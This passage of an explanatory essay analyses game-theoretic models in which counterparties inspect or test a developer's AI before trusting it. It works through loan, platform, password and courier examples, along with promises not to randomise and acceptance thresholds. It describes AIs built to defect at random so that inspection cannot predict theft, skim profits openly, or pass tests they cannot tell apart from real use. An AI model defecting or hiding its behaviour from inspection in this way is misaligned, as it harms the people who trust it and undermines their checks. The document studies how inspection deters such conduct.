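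On average she gets about 3.4 and the developer gets about 17.2, so both do better than in the old equilibrium, where they got nothing. But an inspection that revealed the exact action, at the same $2,000 cost, would allow an equilibrium in which she gets 17.6 and the developer gets 20. Making the current inspection cheaper wouldn't raise her payoff that far, because it reaches only about 5.9 as the cost approaches zero. If the current inspection costs more than about $4,760, its equilibrium disappears.

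Theorem 5.4 generalises the example to games with any number of levels of trust. In these games the AI can only cooperate or defect, and it always gains by defecting if trusted at all. More trust increases what both sides gain from cooperation, but also what the AI can take. Three further requirements limit where the theorem applies:

- The AI must not be able to tell how far the counterparty trusts it. Otherwise it could defect whenever she trusted it partly and cooperate 5/6 of the time when she trusted it fully, and Theorem 5.1 would apply.
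- Some lower level of trust must offer a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. In the example, partial trust risks $25,000 to gain $10,000, while full trust risks $100,000 to gain $20,000. Simply lending half the money wouldn't work, because it would halve the gain and the risk together, and the AI's cooperation rate would fall to 5/6 again.
- The developer must value full trust highly enough. In the example, full trust in the 88.2% AI is worth $29,400 to it. If it were worth less than about $17,600, the developer would do better to send an AI that cooperated about 71% of the time and settle for partial trust.

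Many lenders could meet the requirement about risk, for example by asking for collateral. But an AI would usually know about collateral, so hiding the level of trust may be harder.

### Trust combined with coordination

Inspection can also help if the two sides have to coordinate as well as trust each other. If they only need to choose the same option, inspection can prevent some of the worst mismatches, but it can't get them a better result than settling on a good option would.

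Kovařík and colleagues give an example that adds trust. A developer and a counterparty each choose one of two trading platforms, and they can do business only if they choose the same one. If they choose different platforms, they both get 0. Either side can instead opt out and get 1. If they meet, the counterparty can trust the developer's AI or walk away. If she trusts it and it cooperates, each side gets 20. If she trusts it and it defects, she gets −99 and the developer gets 40. If she walks away, the developer gets −99, while she gets 10 on one platform and 9 on the other.

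Without inspection, the AI would defect if the counterparty trusted it, so the counterparty would walk away once they had met, and the developer would lose 99. The developer opts out to avoid this loss, and the counterparty opts out too. In the only equilibrium, they get 1 each.

With inspection, the developer again lowers the AI's cooperation rate until trusting it is no better for her than walking away. That rate is 91.6% on the platform where walking away gives her 10, and 90.8% on the one where it gives her 9. But here she still profits, because she averages 10 or 9 and would get only 1 by opting out. She prefers the first platform. The developer slightly prefers the second, because its AI can defect a little more often there.

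This disagreement gives her a reason to inspect. If inspecting lowers her payoff by 1, there is an equilibrium in which the developer sends its AI to her preferred platform eight times in nine and to the developer's preferred platform the rest of the time. She inspects more than 99% of the time to find out which platform to use, and otherwise goes to her preferred one and trusts the AI without inspecting. Her average payoff is about 8.9 and the developer's is about 21.7.

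For this to work in general, Theorem 5.9 requires that no platform be the favourite of both sides, since otherwise the developer would always choose it and its counterparty would have nothing to learn. The developer must also lose enough when she walks away after they have met, because that loss deters it from sending an AI that always defects.

Kovařík and colleagues point out that the equilibrium is fragile. If the developer uses its favourite platform slightly too often, the counterparty will start inspecting every time. The developer can then use that platform every time, which leaves the counterparty with no reason to inspect, and both sides go back to opting out. The partial-trust equilibrium doesn't have this weakness.

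## The developer's promise to build only AIs that do not randomise

With the $100,000 loan, the counterparty can't trust partly or choose the platform, so inspection can help her only if something stops the developer from lowering the AI's cooperation rate to 5/6. Kovařík suggested that the developer could commit to sending only AIs that do not randomise. This makes the loan possible again but doesn't guarantee it, and in some other games the same promise hurts the developer, the counterparty or both.

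### What the promise rules out

In the loan game, the promise leaves the developer with only two AIs to choose from, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The developer can still choose between them privately, with any probabilities, and doesn't have to tell anyone which one it has sent.

The promise therefore ensures only that a counterparty who inspects the AI learns exactly what it will do. It does not limit how often the developer's AIs defect.

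A promise to send a cooperative AI would be much stronger, because it would also rule out the AI that always defects. A developer could instead commit publicly to a full mixed strategy, such as an AI with a cooperation rate of 84%. Knowing this rate, the counterparty would lend without inspecting. The table compares these promises when an inspection costs $2,000, with average payoffs in thousands of dollars.

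| What the developer promises to send | Counterparty | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any AI it likes | 0 | 0 |
| Only AIs that do not randomise (good equilibrium) | 17.6 | 20 |
| Only AIs that always cooperate | 20 | 20 |
| Only AIs that cooperate 84% of the time | 0.8 | 32.8 |

In games where the AI sees the counterparty's move before responding, an AI that doesn't randomise follows a fixed plan. It may treat a large loan differently from a small one, but it always treats the same loan the same way.

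### How the loan becomes possible again

Neither of the papers on simulation contains a result about this promise, but one follows from combining them. If an AI always takes the same action, that action has a probability of 100%, so a counterparty who learns the AI's probabilities also learns its action. She responds the same way and pays the same fee as she would if inspection revealed the exact action. Mixed-strategy simulation and pure-strategy simulation are therefore the same game once the developer can send only such AIs. Kovařík and colleagues make the related point, in a footnote to their 2024 paper, that a developer certain to face exact inspection gains nothing from an AI that randomises, so it might as well send one that doesn't.

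The loan then works like the Bobble example. The promise prevents the developer from replacing the honest AI with one that cooperates 99% of the time. As before, each side must be indifferent between its two options, so the developer sends the dishonest AI with probability *d* = 2% (from 20 − 120*d* = 20(1 − *d*) − 2) and the counterparty inspects with probability *s* = 80% (from 20 = 100(1 − *s*)).

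On average the lender gets 17.6 and the developer gets 20. An honest loan goes ahead in 98% of cases, she catches a dishonest AI in 1.6%, and she loses her money in the remaining 0.4%.

This can happen without anyone randomising, because the 2% could be the share of developers who cheat, as long as the counterparty can't tell in advance which ones they are.

As in the Bobble example, some uncertainty has to remain, or the counterparty would stop inspecting and the developer could cheat freely. The developer can't remove this uncertainty by announcing that this AI is the honest one, since a cheating developer would announce the same thing. To remove it, the developer would have to commit to building the honest AI, which is the stronger promise it was trying to avoid.

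### The bad equilibrium remains

Even with the promise, there is still an equilibrium in which the counterparty walks away, as there is with exact inspection. If she expects the dishonest AI, she won't pay $2,000 to confirm it, and a developer that always sends that AI is keeping its promise not to randomise.

The promise makes the bad equilibrium harder to sustain. Without it, refusal is stable whenever the chance of defection is at least one in six, because the developer can build a single AI that defects at random with that probability, and inspecting it would not reveal whether it will defect. If the developer makes the promise, refusal is stable only if at least 90% of the AIs the counterparty might face would defect. At any lower rate, honest AIs are common enough to make a $2,000 inspection worthwhile.

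A few reliably honest developers are then enough to remove the bad equilibrium. If one developer in five always sends an honest AI and the others keep the promise, she always does better by inspecting than by walking away, and the only equilibrium is the one in which she averages $17,600. With the same share of honest developers but no promise, she averaged $2,000.

### The general result

The same reasoning gives a proposition that would establish Kovařík's claim for a whole class of games:

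*Take a generalised trust game with finitely many actions. Suppose that whenever the counterparty has several equally good responses to one of the developer's actions, the developer gets the same payoff from each. Suppose also that the developer can send only AIs that do not randomise, and that the counterparty knows this. Then, if mixed-strategy simulation costs little enough, there is an equilibrium in which she inspects with positive probability and both players do strictly better than in every Nash equilibrium of the original game.*

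The proof first shows that, under the promise, the game has the same payoffs as the simulation game in the 2023 paper. The equilibrium then follows from Theorem 5 of that paper. In the 2024 model the counterparty breaks ties in the developer's favour, while the 2023 model allows other rules. The condition on ties also makes this difference irrelevant, because it ensures that the developer gets the same payoff either way.

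Theorem 5 gives this result only if the developer makes the promise. Kovařík and colleagues point out that mixed-strategy simulation is equivalent to exact simulation of a larger game, in which every possible AI is a separate action. In the larger loan game, the developer's best commitment is the AI that cooperates 5/6 of the time. That AI leaves the counterparty with nothing, so the larger game is not a generalised trust game. The promise rules out that AI, and full cooperation becomes the developer's best commitment again.

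The proposition's baseline is the original game, where nobody can inspect. If inspection already helps, the developer may prefer to stay free to randomise. In the partial-trust example, the promise raises the counterparty's average payoff from about $3,400 to $17,600 and the developer's from about $17,200 to $20,000. But if stealing the full loan were worth $400,000 to the developer instead of $100,000, the developer would average about $20,800 by randomising. It would then rather not promise, even though the counterparty would still gain just as much from the promise. The developer is indifferent between promising and staying free to randomise when the theft is worth $300,000.

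### Small thefts that don't depend on chance

The AI has only two options in the loan game, and the promise's effect depends heavily on this. Suppose the AI can also repay the loan but keep $39,000 of the $40,000 profit, leaving the counterparty with $1,000. The developer can send an AI that always does this without breaking the promise, because that AI doesn't randomise.

The developer now has no reason to build the honest AI. A counterparty who inspects the skimming AI will accept it, because $1,000 is better than nothing and she has already paid the inspection fee. One who lends without inspecting won't notice the difference in time. Either way, the developer earns $39,000 instead of $20,000. But the counterparty can foresee that she would spend $2,000 on an inspection to earn at most $1,000 from the loan, so she doesn't inspect, and the loan falls through as before.

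The proposition still holds in this game, but the inspection fee now has to be less than about $990, and even then the counterparty averages less than $1,000. If the AI could skim in finer steps, the fee would have to be lower still. The promise stops the developer from taking almost all of the counterparty's gain by randomising, but the developer can still take it openly. The promise is most useful where the terms of the deal are already settled and the AI can only keep or break them.

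### When randomness protects the developer

Randomness can also protect a deal. In an example from the 2023 paper, the counterparty proposes a joint project to the developer. If the developer accepts, each side earns 100, and the developer locks its profits behind a four-letter password. The counterparty can then try to guess it. A correct guess raises her payoff to 200 and cuts the developer's to −10. A wrong guess sends her to jail, for a payoff of −999.

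Promising to build only AIs that do not randomise would make this project fail, though it would go ahead without the promise. There are 456,976 possible passwords. If the AI picks one at random, the counterparty learns nothing useful by inspecting its probabilities, so she leaves the account alone. An AI that doesn't randomise has a fixed password, which an inspection would reveal. The developer could choose privately among 456,976 such AIs, but that would only protect it from a counterparty who didn't inspect. Theft would earn her an extra 100, so with an inspection fee of 2 she would inspect unless the developer almost always turned the project down.

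This doesn't contradict the proposition, because the project is not a generalised trust game. The players already have a good equilibrium, and a developer that had to reveal its exact action in advance would do best to decline.

Theorem 5.11 of the 2024 paper gives a worse case. Kovařík and colleagues start with the partial-trust game, let the developer opt out, and add a password for the counterparty to guess. If inspection reveals only probabilities, the game has an equilibrium that is better for both players than no deal. If inspection reveals the exact action, the developer opts out, and both end up worse off than if the counterparty had walked away. The theorem is about inspection, but a promise not to randomise turns the first kind of inspection into the second. In this game, the promise would therefore remove the good equilibrium that inspection had created.

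A high inspection fee can sometimes protect the developer's secrets. In another example from the 2023 paper, the developer chooses between an honest project that earns each side 100 and a rigged game that takes 150 from the counterparty. If the counterparty inspects, she can steal an extra 100 from the project or win 150 in the rigged game. At a fee of 101, theft alone isn't worth an inspection, but a small risk of the rigged game makes it worthwhile. She inspects a quarter of the time and averages about 99, while the developer averages about 75. If inspection were free, she would always inspect, and the developer would refuse to play.

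The developer might do better to promise only that chance will play no part in whether its AI repays the loan, leaving the AI free to generate random passwords. In the model, this narrower promise would stop the cooperation rate from unravelling and keep the account safe. But it would be harder to check, because the AI would still have a source of random numbers and might use it when deciding whether to repay.

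### When one side can only gain at the other's expense

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so no promise can make both better off. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which each player picks a whole number from 1 to *N*. If the numbers match, the developer pays the counterparty 1. Otherwise, the counterparty pays the developer 1. With 100 numbers and an AI that picks at random, the developer wins 99 times in 100 and averages 0.98. If the AI's number is fixed and inspection is cheap, the counterparty inspects the AI every time and picks the same number, so the developer always loses 1. No developer would voluntarily promise not to randomise in such a game, and a regulator who imposed the promise would only move money from the developer to the counterparty.

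Predictability can also favour the developer. Their 2023 paper includes a small game that shows this, with the counterparty's payoff first:

| | AI plays left | AI plays right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterparty plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Counterparty plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the developer whatever the counterparty does. The counterparty therefore expects left and plays down, which gives her 2 and the developer 1. If inspection reveals only probabilities and the AI can randomise, this is still the only equilibrium. The promise preserves this equilibrium but adds a second. With a fee of 0.2, the developer plays right 90% of the time in the second equilibrium, and the counterparty inspects half the time and otherwise plays up. She averages 0.9 and the developer gets 2, so she loses more than the developer gains compared with the first equilibrium.

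Chicken, a game in which each side hopes that the other will give way, raises a similar problem. Suppose that a developer and a counterparty are dividing the profits of a deal. If one insists on the larger share and the other gives way, they get 15 and 5. If both give way, they get 10 each, and if both insist, they get nothing. The developer can build an AI that always insists and still keep its promise, because that AI does not randomise. A counterparty who inspects the AI will give way, since 5 is better than nothing.

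Schelling's house buyer used the same tactic when he limited his own options and made sure the seller knew it. Kovařík and colleagues note that in games like Chicken, paying the counterparty to inspect removes the equilibrium she prefers. That equilibrium survives if she has to pay a fee to inspect. She then benefits from being known never to inspect, because a developer that expects her to insist without inspecting sends an AI that gives way.

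### Other promises that remove options

Game theorists have studied promises to give up options in games without inspection. In Renou's *Commitment games* (2009), the players first commit to a subset of their strategies and then play the game that remains. Bade, Haeringer and Renou showed in *Bilateral commitment* (2009) that such commitments can lead to outcomes better than every Nash equilibrium of the original game.

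In the prisoner's dilemma, no commitment by one player alone brings about cooperation, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A developer's promise not to randomise wouldn't help, because the counterparty would defect against every AI and so would have no reason to inspect.

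In *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017), players take turns giving up actions. In one example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. There is also a third action, "painful", which gives both players 0.5 when one uses it against a defector. The first player gives up defection. If the second player still defected, the first would respond with the painful action and both would get 0.5. The second player therefore gives up defection too, after which cooperation is best for both. Without the painful action, the second player would keep the option to defect, so the first would not give up defection.

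Deng and Conitzer show that a sequence of such steps can work only if no player could guarantee themselves more by stopping partway. They also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether players can reach a given outcome by giving up single actions, even in three rounds.

The result is more positive when players can also cap the probability of an action. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the players can take turns lowering their caps on defection, and a coin toss after each step decides whether the process ends. Neither player knows which step will be the last, so neither has an obvious moment to stop cooperating.

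A cap of this kind would solve the loan problem without any inspection. If the developer could promise that its AIs would defect no more than 10% of the time overall, the counterparty would lend and earn $8,000 on average, and the developer would earn $28,000. The promise not to randomise doesn't limit how often the AIs defect overall. In the original loan game, it removes none of the developer's options, because the developer can still cooperate, defect, or do either with any probability. It removes options only in the larger game, where the developer chooses among AIs and the counterparty might inspect them.

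The promise not to randomise also differs from promises that people can check by watching what happens. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies announcements that a player will not take certain actions, which others can verify after the game. A defection looks the same afterwards whether the AI was built to defect or defected by chance, so one loan can't show whether the developer kept its word.

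Renou's framework raises the question of whether a developer would choose this promise. If it could bind itself to any set of AIs, it would do better to promise to build only the AI that cooperates 84% of the time, which would earn it $32,800 and leave the counterparty with $800. It has a reason to promise not to randomise only if nobody would believe a promise about exact probabilities. A promise to send only honest AIs would also remove the bad equilibrium and earn the developer the same $20,000 as a promise not to randomise, so the latter, weaker promise is attractive only if it is easier to believe.

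## The counterparty's promise to walk away from uncooperative AIs

An AI can openly skim the profit because a counterparty who has already paid for an inspection will accept any AI that leaves her slightly better off. Kovařík's other suggestion addresses this by having the counterparty name an acceptance threshold *t*. She promises to refuse any AI that she inspects and finds to cooperate less often than *t*, even if trusting it would earn her money.

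In the $100,000 loan, a counterparty who has made no such promise accepts any AI that cooperates at least 5/6 (83.3%) of the time. If she promises to turn down AIs that cooperate less than 90% of the time, her behavior changes only towards those between 83.3% and 90%. For example, she turns down an AI that cooperates 88% of the time, even though lending to it would earn her $5,600 on average. She doesn't promise to inspect AIs, and can still lend without doing so.

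Both papers on simulation exclude this kind of promise because they assume that a counterparty who has inspected an AI always plays a best response to it. In the 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues suggest going beyond this assumption in future work. The analysis below does so by assuming that the counterparty will keep her promise.

### The loan with a threshold

Neither paper derives the equilibrium of the loan game with a threshold, but it can be found with the method used for exact inspection. Suppose an inspection costs $2,000 and reveals only probabilities, and the developer can send any AI it likes.

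If the developer's AI meets the threshold, the counterparty accepts it whether or not she inspects. The developer then does best with an AI that only just meets the threshold, which earns 100 − 80*t* in thousands of dollars. If the AI falls short, the developer profits only when the counterparty lends blindly, so it might as well send one that always defects. Suppose she inspects with probability *s* and otherwise lends blindly. The defecting AI then earns 100(1 − *s*) on average, so the developer is indifferent between the two AIs when *s* = 0.8*t*.

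The counterparty must be indifferent too. If the AI meets the threshold, she gains nothing by inspecting it and loses the $2,000 fee. If it always defects, inspecting saves her $100,000. These balance when 2% of AIs defect, so the developer sends the AI that just meets the threshold 98% of the time. The average payoffs are:

Counterparty: 0.98(120*t* − 100) − 2

Developer: 100 − 80*t*

| Threshold | How often she inspects | Counterparty | Developer |
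| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 80% | 17.6 | 20 |
| 95% | 76% | 11.7 | 24 |
| 90% | 72% | 5.8 | 28 |

At a threshold of 100%, the result is the same as when the developer promises not to randomise. The counterparty refuses every randomising AI that she inspects, so the developer does better without one. Compared with a fully cooperative AI, a 99% AI still earns the developer an extra $800 if the counterparty doesn't inspect, but it now loses the developer the whole $20,000 if she does. She inspects 80% of the time, so the 99% AI would earn only $4,160 on average.

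At a threshold of 90%, the loan still goes ahead nearly every time, but the AI steals the money in about 10% of cases. Almost all of these thefts are by AIs that meet the threshold but happen to defect, which this kind of inspection could not have predicted.

The lowest useful threshold is just above 85%. Below that, the counterparty's profits from lending don't cover her inspections, and she does better by walking away. The minimum rises with the inspection fee, and would be about 90% if an inspection cost $7,000.

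Each percentage point she adds to the threshold raises her average payoff by about $1,180 and lowers the developer's by $800. She would therefore choose 100% if developers could build an AI that never defects. If they could reach only 95%, a threshold of 100% would end lending, while one of 95% would earn her $11,700.

She can also state the threshold in money. If she promises to refuse any AI that would earn her less than $20,000 on average, she turns away the AI that skims $39,000 of the profit, although that AI never randomises. The good equilibrium then pays her $17,600 again, whereas the developer's promise left her with less than $1,000 in that game. But the same power would let her ask for more than half. If an AI could hand her $39,000 and keep $1,000 for the developer, she could insist on that AI, and the developer would still prefer sending it to being refused. (The developer might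 respond with a demand of its own.)

### Promising to inspect as well

A threshold matters only if the counterparty inspects, and she may decide not to. So the bad equilibrium remains, and her refusal is still stable at every cooperation rate from 0 to 5/6.

A few reliably honest developers would change this, as they would with the developer's promise. If one developer in five always sends a fully cooperative AI and the counterparty's threshold is 100%, she again averages $17,600 in the only equilibrium.

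If she can't count on honest developers, she can remove the bad equilibrium by promising both to inspect every AI and to refuse any that might defect. She might pay the programmer in advance and show the developer the receipt. The developer then earns $20,000 from a fully cooperative AI and nothing from any other, so it sends the cooperative one. She gets $18,000 after paying for the inspection. This is only $400 more than she averages in the good equilibrium with the threshold alone, but she no longer depends on the developer expecting her to inspect.

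If inspection revealed the AI's exact action, it would be enough for the counterparty to promise to inspect, without setting a threshold. If inspection reveals only probabilities, her promise backfires, because the developer sends an AI that cooperates 5/6 of the time and she loses the fee.

However, she doesn't have to inspect every time. Economists have studied similar promises in inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources deals with someone who may want to hide illegal actions. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys this work, including "leadership", in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. In the loan game, the counterparty could commit to inspecting slightly more than 80% of the time, with a threshold of 100%. Defecting would then earn the developer slightly less than cooperating, so it would always cooperate. She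 would spend about $1,600 on inspections on average and keep about $18,400.

The table compares these promises and shows average payoffs in thousands of dollars. Where the bad equilibrium remains possible, the table shows the payoffs from the good equilibrium.

| What the counterparty promises | Counterparty | Developer | Is the bad equilibrium still possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To refuse any AI that she finds might defect | 17.6 | 20 | Yes |
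| To inspect every AI | −2 | 33.3 | No |
| To inspect every AI and refuse any that might defect | 18 | 20 | No |
| To inspect just over 80% of the time and refuse any AI that she finds might defect | 18.4 | 20 | No |

The least demanding of these promises is harder to check than the others. If the counterparty skips an inspection, the developer can't tell whether she planned to inspect 80% of the time or 50%.

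### Refusing only some of the time

A strict threshold makes the counterparty refuse profitable deals when an AI falls short by accident. If an honest developer's AI has a fault that makes it defect 1% of the time, a counterparty with a threshold of 100% turns down an average profit of $18,800. She could instead accept such an AI most of the time, as long as she refused it often enough that no developer would gain by building it on purpose.

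The counterparty's promise follows a rule for unfair offers that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). The rule is to accept less than your fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. His example is a prisoner's dilemma played four times, in which each player gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose you consider 12 each to be fair, and the other player can read your source code. If you would accept 9 for yourself and 14 for the other player, the other player would offer you nothing better. But you can safely accept 10 for yourself and 11 for the other player, because the other player would have done better by agreeing to 12 each.

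*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises and generalises this idea by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. In the loan game, the counterparty could count an outcome as fair if the developer earns no more than $20,000 on average, the amount it would earn from a fully cooperative AI.

If she inspects every AI, she can apply the rule by choosing how often to accept each one. An AI with a cooperation rate of *q* earns the developer 100 − 80*q* if she accepts it. To keep the developer's average at 20 or less, she can accept it with a probability of at most 20/(100 − 80*q*). The limit is 60% for an AI that cooperates 83.3% of the time and about 96% for one that cooperates 99% of the time, so an honest developer whose AI has a small fault would rarely lose the deal.

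If she sometimes lends without inspecting, she has to be stricter when she does inspect, because the developer has some chance of getting a bad AI past her uninspected. If she inspects 80% of the time, she can accept an 83.3% AI in at most half of her inspections. At that limit, the developer would get the same average payoff from that AI as it would if she could inspect the AI's exact action.

At exactly these probabilities, the developer earns as much from the worse AI as from the honest one, so it has no reason to prefer the honest one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that it is prudent to assume an indifferent opponent will choose whatever hurts you most. The counterparty should therefore refuse slightly more often than the formula requires.

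Yudkowsky adds that the other side's outside opportunities count too. Suppose the developer can take a refused 83.3% AI to a second lender, who also inspects every AI and accepts this one 60% of the time. The developer's overall chance of a loan rises to 84%, and its average payoff to $28,000. The honest AI would be the better choice again only if each lender accepted the 83.3% AI less than about 37% of the time.

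### Letting tests decide

A counterparty who can't see an AI's exact probabilities may be able to get a similar effect from repeated tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models a tester who runs an AI one or more times and deploys it only if it behaves well every time. This rule is fixed in advance, so only the AI has a decision to make. In this model, tests can screen out misaligned AIs, because the chance that an AI which sometimes misbehaves will pass every test shrinks exponentially with the number of tests. Tests can also discipline an AI by giving even a misaligned one a reason to behave well most or all of the time.

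In the loan game, suppose the counterparty always runs a fixed number of tests, *n*, and lends only if the AI cooperates in all of them. Suppose also that the AI can't tell a test from the real loan and makes a fresh random choice each time. An AI that cooperates with probability *q* then passes all the tests with probability *q*ⁿ, so it earns the developer *q*ⁿ(100 − 80*q*) on average.

With three tests, the developer does best with an AI that cooperates 93.75% of the time, which earns the developer about $20,600. With four tests, it does best with one that always cooperates. The table shows why the extra test changes the best choice.

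| AI's cooperation rate | Highest acceptance rate that gives the developer no gain | Chance of passing four tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| 95% | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 71.4% | 65.6% |
| 83.3% | 60% | 48.2% |

The tests produce the random refusals by themselves, so the counterparty doesn't need to know an AI's cooperation rate or calculate an acceptance probability for it. But she still has to run all four tests before every loan, and she would be tempted to skip them if she expected the AI to be honest.

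### Beyond the loan

The threshold relies on the counterparty's ability to walk away, which leaves the developer with nothing. In other games, she needs some other response that makes randomising unprofitable. The following proposition says how strong that response has to be:

*Take a generalised trust game that meets the conditions of Theorem 5 in the 2023 paper. Suppose that, for every AI that randomises, the counterparty has a response that gives the developer no more on average than it would get if she could inspect the AI's exact action. If she commits to using this response whenever she finds such an AI, and mixed-strategy simulation costs little enough, there is an equilibrium in which she inspects with positive probability and both players do strictly better than in every Nash equilibrium of the original game.*

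The proof starts from the equilibrium for exact inspection that Theorem 5 guarantees, in which the developer privately chooses at random among AIs that don't randomise. The developer could instead send one AI that makes the same random choice itself. It would gain nothing by doing so, because its average payoff would be the same if the counterparty didn't inspect, and her promised response would give it no more if she did. Since the counterparty meets only AIs that don't randomise, her payoffs are the same as under exact inspection, and she has no reason to change her strategy.

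In the loan game, walking away meets this condition easily. The developer gets nothing, whereas it would get 20*q* on average from exact inspection of an AI with a cooperation rate of *q*.

Now suppose the counterparty can't withdraw her money and can only freeze one of her two accounts. Each side gets $20,000 if the AI is honest and she leaves both accounts open, or $10,000 if she freezes one. If the AI robs an open account, she loses $100,000 and the developer gains $30,000. If it tries to rob a frozen one, both get nothing. An exact inspection would tell her which account to freeze. But if the AI picks an account at random, freezing either one stops only half the thefts, so the developer still gets $15,000 on average. No response meets the condition in the proposition. A good equilibrium still exists in this game, but she has to inspect two-thirds of the time instead of one-third.

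If the counterparty can also promise to inspect every AI, she has a strong enough response in every generalised trust game. The response only has to hold the developer below what it would get from its best public commitment to a single action, which in these examples is cooperation. That commitment gives the developer more than any Nash equilibrium of the original game, and every such equilibrium gives it at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever she did. No AI can therefore guarantee the developer as much as the commitment would, so she can always respond to a different AI in a way that makes it less profitable than the commitment. In the example with two accounts, the developer gets 15 from the AI that robs at random and 20 from the honest one.

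The developer's only sensible choice is then the AI that carries out its best commitment. Both players do better than in every equilibrium of the original game, as long as the inspection costs less than the counterparty gains. In some games, though, the response the counterparty has to threaten might hurt her far more than walking away from a loan would.

### Outside options and revenge

A counterparty may also turn down a deal because she has a better option elsewhere. Many economic models of bargaining have treated such an outside option as what a player gets if the talks fail, and used it as the starting point for dividing the gains. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared this approach with a strategic analysis, which predicts that an outside option has no effect on the final deal unless the bargainer would leave to take it. The experiment indicated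 that the strategic prediction performed well compared with the conventional one.

An outside option can't make the inspection worth paying for, because the developer would leave the counterparty with no more than that option is worth. In the loan game, suppose she could earn a safe $8,000 elsewhere. She would then refuse any AI that cooperated less than 90% of the time, without having promised to. But the developer would respond by sending a 90% AI, which would earn her exactly $8,000 before the inspection fee. She would do better to skip the inspection and take the $8,000 elsewhere, so the loan would still fall through. By contrast, if walking away earns her nothing, a promise to refuse AIs below 90% earns her $5,800 on average in the good equilibrium.

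The promise also differs from a threat of revenge. If the counterparty could credibly threaten to respond to a theft by doing more than $80,000 worth of damage to the developer, the developer would have no reason to steal. The counterparty could then lend without inspecting and keep the full $20,000. But if a theft happened anyway, she would have to pay for the retaliation on top of the $100,000 she had already lost.

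The counterparty refuses before she hands over any money. If she refuses a 99% AI, she loses the inspection fee and an average profit of $18,800, but she puts none of the $100,000 at risk. However, she also punishes the developer for a theft that hasn't happened and had only a 1% chance of happening.

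## How strong each commitment has to be

In 2025, Kovařík proposed measuring the strength of a commitment by the largest gain the promiser will reliably give up to keep it. A counterparty who keeps a promise to refuse a 99% AI gives up an average profit of $18,800, so a developer should expect her to keep it only if breaking it would cost her more than that.

His formal version adds a stage before the game in which one player may announce an action and a penalty up to a fixed limit. If the player then takes a different action, the penalty comes off their payoff. Raising the limit can make the good outcome an equilibrium, though in some games no limit is high enough. In the other games, the lowest limit that works is how strong the commitment has to be.

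### The package

In Kovařík's example, a customer considers hiring a courier. If he delivers her package, she gets 50 and he gets 10. If he throws it away and keeps the fee, she loses 100 and he gets 25. If she doesn't hire him, both get nothing. Throwing the package away earns him 15 more than delivering it, so a promise to deliver needs a strength of 15.

A stronger commitment also costs more. Suppose people will trust the courier's word against temptations of up to $5. For $100, a lawyer will write him a contract that holds up to $100,000, at which point he would rather leave the country for good than keep it. He needs the contract to resist a temptation of $15, but the job is worth only $10 to him, so he doesn't buy the contract and the customer doesn't hire him.

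Kovařík then raises the stakes and adds inspection. The courier would now gain 900 by stealing the package, so his promise to deliver it has to withstand a temptation of 900. The customer could instead threaten to beat him up if he steals it. She would risk jail, which she counts as a loss of 100,000, so her threat has to withstand a temptation of 100,000 not to carry it out. But if the courier delivers by robot, she can pay a programmer $100 to check its code. She then only needs to promise to have every robot checked before she trusts it. Breaking that promise would save her at most the $100 fee, and a courier who believes her will send a robot that won't steal the package.

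The figure of 100 assumes that the check is perfect and that a robot either always delivers or always steals. Kovařík concedes that if the courier could send a robot with a small chance of stealing, she might also have to promise to refuse such robots, which would require a stronger commitment.

### The same measure applied to the loan

The loan game shows how much more. Neither paper on simulation measures the strength of commitments, so the figures in this table are derived from the game's payoffs and the equilibria described earlier. An inspection costs $2,000 and reveals only probabilities. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars, and the payoffs are averages in the good equilibrium.

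| Promise (derived figures) | Temptation to resist | Counterparty | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer sends only AIs that always cooperate, and nobody inspects | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Developer sends only AIs that do not randomise | 13.3 | 17.6 | 20 |
| Counterparty refuses any AI she finds below 100% | up to 20 | 17.6 | 20 |
| Counterparty refuses any AI she finds below 90% | up to 8 | 5.8 | 28 |
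| Counterparty inspects every AI and refuses any below 100% | 2 to inspect, up to 20 to refuse | 18 | 20 |
| Counterparty inspects every AI and refuses any below 90% | 2 to inspect, up to 8 to refuse | 6 | 28 |

A developer that breaks its promise not to randomise does best with an AI that cooperates 5/6 of the time, which earns it 33.3 instead of 20. This gain of 13.3 is a sixth of the 80 it could gain by breaking a promise to cooperate, because the AI defects only one time in six. If the developer pays a penalty only when the counterparty inspects the AI and discovers the breach, the penalty has to be 16.7 rather than 13.3, because she inspects only 80% of the time.

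A weaker promise would leave the counterparty with no profit at all. Suppose the penalty for randomising is certain but only $10,000. If the counterparty is always willing either to inspect or to lend, the 5/6 AI earns the developer $23,300 after the penalty, which is still more than the honest AI earns. The developer therefore never sends the honest AI, and the counterparty can't profit from any AI the developer would send instead.

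The counterparty's promise works more gradually. If her acceptance threshold is *t*, an AI just below it would still earn her almost 120*t* − 100, and she must be ready to give up that profit. With a strength of *k*, up to 20, she can therefore hold out for an AI that earns her *k* on average. After the cost of inspections and failed deals, she keeps 0.98*k* − 2, so she starts to profit at a strength of about $2,040, barely more than the inspection fee.

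A low threshold is easier to keep to, but it leaves more of the gain to the developer. In equilibrium the counterparty never has to give up the profit from an AI that falls just short of the threshold, because no developer sends one. But a counterparty who has promised to inspect every AI could save $2,000 on every deal by breaking her promise. The two temptations arise at different moments, so a single penalty of $20,000 would deter both. If inspection revealed the AI's exact action, she would need to resist only the $2,000, as in the package example.

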